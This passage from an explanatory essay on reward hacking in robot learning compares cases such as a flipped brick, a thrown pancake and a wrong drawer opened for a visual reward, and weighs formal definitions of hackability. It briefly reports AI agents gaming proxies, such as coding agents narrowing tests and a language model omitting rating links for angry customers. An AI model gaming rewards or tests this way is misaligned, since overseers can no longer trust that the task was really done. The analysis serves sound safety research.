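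The repair needs no labels, but it makes the reward depend on object state again. The program needs every object's starting position and a way to return the object there, which is easy in a simulator but impractical after each attempt by a physical robot. The robot in these trials could benefit because its policies had been trained in simulation.

### What the drawer's position leaves out

Luo and colleagues treat object state as the truth when they judge the visual reward. State-based checks can be wrong too, as the benchmark audits found, but the choice of threshold doesn't explain this result. When Luo and colleagues varied the upper drawer's 20-millimetre threshold from 5 to 50 millimetres, Robometer training still produced 8 to 11 points more wrong-drawer failures than the state-based reward did.

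The state-based reward is still a proxy, because it measures only how far the middle drawer is open at the end. A robot that opens both drawers gets the full reward, and the evaluation counts the episode as a success. Over eight state-trained runs, the share of episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one out by more than 20 millimetres rose by 3.7 percentage points. The re-rendered reward also ignores the upper drawer, because the images are re-rendered with that drawer back in place before Robometer scores them. Across all episodes, successful or not, the share in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points with the re-rendered reward and 5.0 with the state-based one.

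These episodes are successes if the designer only wants the middle drawer open. If the other drawers should stay as they were, the episodes are gaming under the proxy-outcome test, and neither reward discourages them.

To correct this, Luo and colleagues tried using Robometer's score but withholding the reward whenever another object moved more than 1 millimetre. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer further than that, so almost every success lost its reward. After training, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 episodes. A looser limit might have worked better, but the designer would then have to decide how far the other drawers may move.

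## Why the test sorts these cases so easily

A robot with the instruction to open the middle drawer has plainly failed if it opens the upper one instead. Most of the earlier cases are about as easy to judge, although very different faults caused them:

| Case | Quantity read | What the policy did | Outcome achieved? | Would the intended behaviour have earned more? | Trained on that quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
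| Brick, flipped | Height of one point on the brick | Turned the brick over | No | Probably, under the whole reward | Yes |
| Brick, held | Height, then position on the other brick | Kept the brick in the air | No | Yes | Yes |
| Butter | Closeness to the plate | Stopped beside the plate | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Pancake | Time until it hits the floor | Threw it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can | The can's final position | Pushed it | Yes, unless the task includes a grasp | No, the same | Yes |
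| Block on a table | The block's position in the room | Moved the table | Not if the goal is a spot on the table | Probably the same | Yes |
| Simulated grasp | Whether the gripper holds the object after lifting | Pressed down until the fingers snapped around it | Only in simulation | No, the same | Yes |
| Bell | Contact reported by the simulator | Stopped above the bell | No | No, the same | Probably not |
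| Drawer | Camera images | Opened the wrong drawer | No | Slightly | Yes |

The robot failed in all three cases, but doing the task would have earned more reward with the pancake, probably less with the butter and the same with the bell. Whether it failed therefore had little to do with whether the reward favoured failure. The proxy-outcome test is easy to apply partly because it requires knowing what the formula measured and what happened to the object, but not why the policy behaved as it did.

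### Wrong rewards and local optima

The cause still matters to a designer who has to fix the behaviour. The butter robot's reward favoured waiting, so more training would probably not have helped. The arms that threw the pancake and held the brick were at local optima, so better exploration might have been enough. With the can and the simulated grasp, the intended and unintended behaviours earn the same reward, so a policy may learn whichever is easier.

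Popov and colleagues mention both dangers. A shaping reward typically changes which policy is best, and in a complex task a small mistake can also "lead to complete failure of learning". Flipping the brick was probably a failure of learning, since stacking it would still have earned more reward.

However, better exploration is not a safe fix. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with HalfCheetah, the simulated runner that once learned to travel on its back. The policy found a cartwheel that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

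### What makes the verdicts easy

When a reward is a formula over object state, the designer can usually write the intended outcome in the same variables. The flipped brick needs a condition on its top face, the pancake needs one on its distance from the pan, and the block on the moving table needs one on its position relative to the table. By contrast, Dharna and colleagues give a suitably polite conversational tone as an example of a goal that is hard to specify precisely.

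But the missing condition is much easier to write after watching the video. Even then, Krakovna and colleagues' fuller specification of a stack accepts a brick that the hand never releases. The behaviour is also just as easy to judge when the proxy is not a formula. In OpenAI's grasping experiment, the proxy came from people's opinions of video clips, and nobody would call a gripper hovering in front of an object a grasp. Shared variables probably help a designer repair the reward more than they help anyone judge the behaviour.

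Most of these failures are also visible at a glance. Song and colleagues rely on this in their audit, where a person reads the instruction and decides from pictures of the scene whether the robot carried it out. The person catches mistakes that the measurements miss. For example, a test program can report that a bottle is lying down when it is standing, because the axes of its 3D model point in an unexpected direction.

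Looking at a robot does not always show whether it did the task. A single picture cannot show whether a robot has shaken a bottle, and people misjudged the hovering gripper while looking straight at it. Song and colleagues also cite FailBench, a test of how well vision-language models judge robot success. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. A video also settles only half of the test, because it does not show which point on the brick the formula measured.

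Hardly anyone argues about the word "stacked" either, although this may be because the flipped brick is a clear case. The four stacking rules compared earlier all reject it, but they disagree about a brick that the hand is still holding and about one that sits upside down on the other. People have argued more about "place", "hold" and "move" because some robots did things that fit one reading of the word and not another.

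These cases are also easy to sort because the policies failed almost completely. The brick stayed on the table and the pancake landed on the floor. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people would not necessarily call it reward hacking if optimising a proxy gave mediocre but not obviously bad results.

A failure to achieve the intended outcome is informative only if success was realistically possible. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in the computer game NetHack, where the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. But almost every entrant fails to reach the real goal, including those that try to make progress, so failure doesn't distinguish the two groups. Robot arms do learn to stack bricks, so an arm that only flips a brick stands out.

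The cases are easy to sort partly because of how they were selected. Krakovna wanted clear hacks for the public list, and Dharna and colleagues curated their 26 cases. Song and colleagues reduced this bias by searching 142 tasks systematically, but they counted a defect only if the pictures made the disagreement clear. The two people who confirmed all 61 defects were therefore judging cases already selected for clarity.

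The reviewer labelled 19 of the 91 RoboTwin cases as wrong, a label that covered both claims the pictures contradicted and cases where the checker had accepted a reasonable success. So at most about a fifth of the cases were rejected because the checker's reading of the task was defensible.

Visibility and shared variables are not enough to make a case easy. In the harder case of the pushed can, anyone can see that the robot pushed it, and a designer could easily write "the gripper held the can" in object state, but people can still disagree about whether the push was gaming. In the easy cases, people also agree on the intended outcome without discussing it.

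### Judging the reward by pairs of policies

The proxy-outcome test applies to behaviour, whereas formal definitions of reward hacking mostly apply to reward functions. The first pancake reward was hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues because some change of policy raised the proxy return and lowered the true return. Whether a reward is hackable in this sense depends on the environment and on which policies are considered.

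The paper's example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms can score higher than another on it while being worse overall. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

The same definition applies to the brick in this toy example. The faulty reward gives 1 per step for a stack and 0.25 per step for a grasp, but it also gives 0.25 per step for a flipped brick. The corrected reward gives nothing for a flip. The true reward is the number of steps, out of 150, in which the red brick is on the blue one.

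| Policy | Faulty reward | Corrected reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip: turns the brick over at step 30 and leaves it | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow stack: lifts at step 100, stacks at step 140 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Quick stack: lifts at step 30, stacks at step 50 | 105 | 105 | 100 |

Changing from the slow stack to the flip raises the faulty return from 20 to 30 and lowers the true return from 10 to 0, so the faulty reward is hackable. The faulty reward still gives the highest return to the quick stack, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The corrected reward ranks all three policies correctly, so it is unhackable if these are the only policies.

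Adding one more policy changes that. An arm that lifts the brick at step 30 and holds it until time runs out earns 30 under the corrected reward, which is more than the slow stack earns, but its true return is 0. Popov and colleagues saw a failure of this kind.

Leaving out the holding policy does not help if policies may act at random. Suppose a policy performs the quick stack in 15% of episodes and does nothing in the rest. On average it earns 15.75 under the corrected reward and 15 under the true reward. The corrected reward ranks this policy below the slow stack, which earns 20, even though the true reward ranks it above the slow stack, which earns 10. Mixtures like this make almost every reward hackable once policies may act at random. Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only policies close to the proxy's optimum does not avoid the problem.

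They concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The brick experiments support this. The full reward is hackable too, because it also rewards holding the brick, yet it finally taught the arm to stack.

### Adding a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that is easier to satisfy in practice. It should exclude proxies that never had anything to do with the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and it should say how bad the result must be before it counts as hacking. They use a base policy for both purposes. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the steps that the base policy takes:

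```
r = average of [(proxy - mean proxy) / sd(proxy)] * [(true - mean true) / sd(true)]
```

Here sd is the standard deviation. As with the pancake, a policy counts as hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's. In the traffic simulation, the base policy imitates ordinary human driving. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under that policy, but self-driving cars trained to increase it block the on-ramps so that highway traffic can move freely.

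In the brick example, we take the slow stack as the base policy. Over its 150 steps, the correlation between the faulty reward and the true one is about 0.90 without discounting, so the faulty reward qualifies as a proxy. The flip is reward hacking because its true return is 0, below the base policy's 10. The faulty reward is not hackable among the three policies, because the policy that scores highest on it has a true return of 100. This definition therefore distinguishes a bad policy from a bad reward, which the condition on pairs of policies cannot do.

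However, the result depends on the base policy. An untrained arm never stacks anything, so its true reward is 0 at every step. The correlation is therefore undefined, and no policy can do worse. If the real arm learned to flip the brick before it had made a stack, its starting policy could not serve as a useful base. The proxy-outcome test does not require comparison with a base policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes this definition as less strict than the one based on pairs of policies, and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable under the less strict definition. The proof covers only optimal policies, so an arm trained on a repaired reward could still get stuck flipping a brick.

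In the drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues, training on Robometer's scores raised success, so the trained policy is not reward hacking if success is the true reward and the initial policy is the base. But under the proxy-outcome test, each episode in which the policy opened the wrong drawer and received a high score is gaming. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 percentage points and successes by 10.2. If the true reward also penalizes opening the wrong drawer, the trained policy is worse than the initial one when the penalty exceeds about 0.94 of the value of a success.

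The test can therefore give different results for a reward and for the behaviour learned from it. The pancake reward, and probably the brick reward, favoured the intended behaviour, but neither arm learned it. Conversely, a policy trained with SAPIEN's cube-lifting formula may lift the cube properly even though holding it just below the threshold would earn more reward.

### Ingenious solutions and gaming

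These verdicts are easy to reach, which seems to conflict with Krakovna and colleagues' remark that they have no objective way to tell welcome solutions from unwanted ones. Their two examples are not hard to separate, because AlphaGo won the game in which it played Move 37, while the arm did not stack the brick.

The result was a better guide to Move 37 than the first impression. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, AlphaGo developer David Silver recalls that Go players first suspected the operator had made a mistake.

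The remark applies better to solutions such as the pushed can, where people may disagree about whether the robot achieved the outcome. Once the designer has stated the outcome, the test gives a definite answer, and anyone using the same statement should reach the same one. But the statement depends on what the designer wants, which can't be determined by measuring the robot.

Krakovna and colleagues also draw their spectrum as a scale of how correct the specification is, with the flipped brick at the low end and Move 37 at the high end. The pancake case is hard to place on it. If correctness is judged by the best policy, the specification was fairly good, but it still led to an unwanted solution.

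### Extra questions for the harder cases

The designer has to decide whether the outcome for the can includes how it gets there. Some recent definitions are meant to avoid this decision by dropping the condition that the outcome fails. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

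If "unintended" means unplanned, pushing the can counts as gaming, even though Li and colleagues welcomed it as a discovery. Move 37 would arguably count too. If "unintended" means unwanted, someone still has to say what the designer wanted.

The bell case also raises the question of whether training on the checker produced the behaviour. The proxy-outcome test does not cover this. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition covers only policies optimised for the proxy, so it does not apply to a policy that never trained on the checker's verdicts.

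For the simulated grasp, the designer has to say whether the outcome must also be possible on a real robot. Dharna and colleagues separate exploits of a flawed environment from exploits of a flawed reward, because in the first case the agent may reach the stated goal by means the designer assumed were impossible. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the environment together define the task. Krakovna and colleagues count exploits of simulator bugs as specification gaming too, reasoning that the designer wrongly assumed something about the physics. That fits their definition only if the intended outcome includes more than what happens in the simulator.

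The pancake case requires a standard for when a policy has satisfied the proxy. Learned visual rewards also require one, because they give scores instead of a pass or fail. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode as a success when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, and this threshold can serve as the standard. In one set of drawer episodes, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

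The definitions give these verdicts on the main cases:

| Behaviour | Proxy satisfied, outcome not achieved | Trained on the proxy, with less true reward than a base policy | Unintended, with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped brick | Gaming of the grasping term | Hacking, if the base policy sometimes stacks | Gaming of the grasping term |
| Thrown pancake | Depends on the standard for the proxy | Hacking, if the base policy keeps it in the pan for longer | Unintended, but the score is far below the maximum |
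| Pushed can | Gaming only if the task includes a grasp | Not hacking, if only the can's position matters | Depends on the meaning of "unintended" |
| Gripper above the bell | Gaming | Does not apply without training on the checker | Gaming |
| Fingers snapping around an object | Gaming, if it must work on a real robot | Hacking, if the base policy does better on a real robot | Gaming |

### Judging acts and purposes

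Researchers who study language-model agents have tried two other approaches. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) judges the act regardless of its outcome. In some of its experiments, a written policy forbids coding agents to change, delete or narrow tests, and the paper argues that a measure based on acts fits such a policy best. A robot's designer could likewise forbid pushing the can or moving the table, but would have to think of each forbidden act before training, and few people would have thought to forbid flipping a brick.

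*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark for AI agents, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show their purpose, for example when an agent looks up a part's name to return stored public answers. It still counts an attempt that the agent later reverses. The benchmark records ambiguous specification gaming separately, and its published audit lists eleven borderline cases that it does not count.

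This standard would be hard to apply to a robot arm. A gripper that stops above a bell makes the same movement whether the policy has learned to satisfy the checker or has imitated a demonstration slightly badly. A comparison can give better evidence than a single episode. In one test from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a language model working in customer service has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The test measures how much more often the model leaves out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. A consistent difference is harder to explain as an accident than one missing link.

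*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, still compares the measured objective with the intended outcome. It warns against combining different mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking, and recommends reporting the rule used to identify an exploit and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

Closing the loophole for a robot requires further training as well as a repaired checker. Rescoring π0.5 with the repaired bell checker removed its successes but could not change its movements, because the policy was not trained further.
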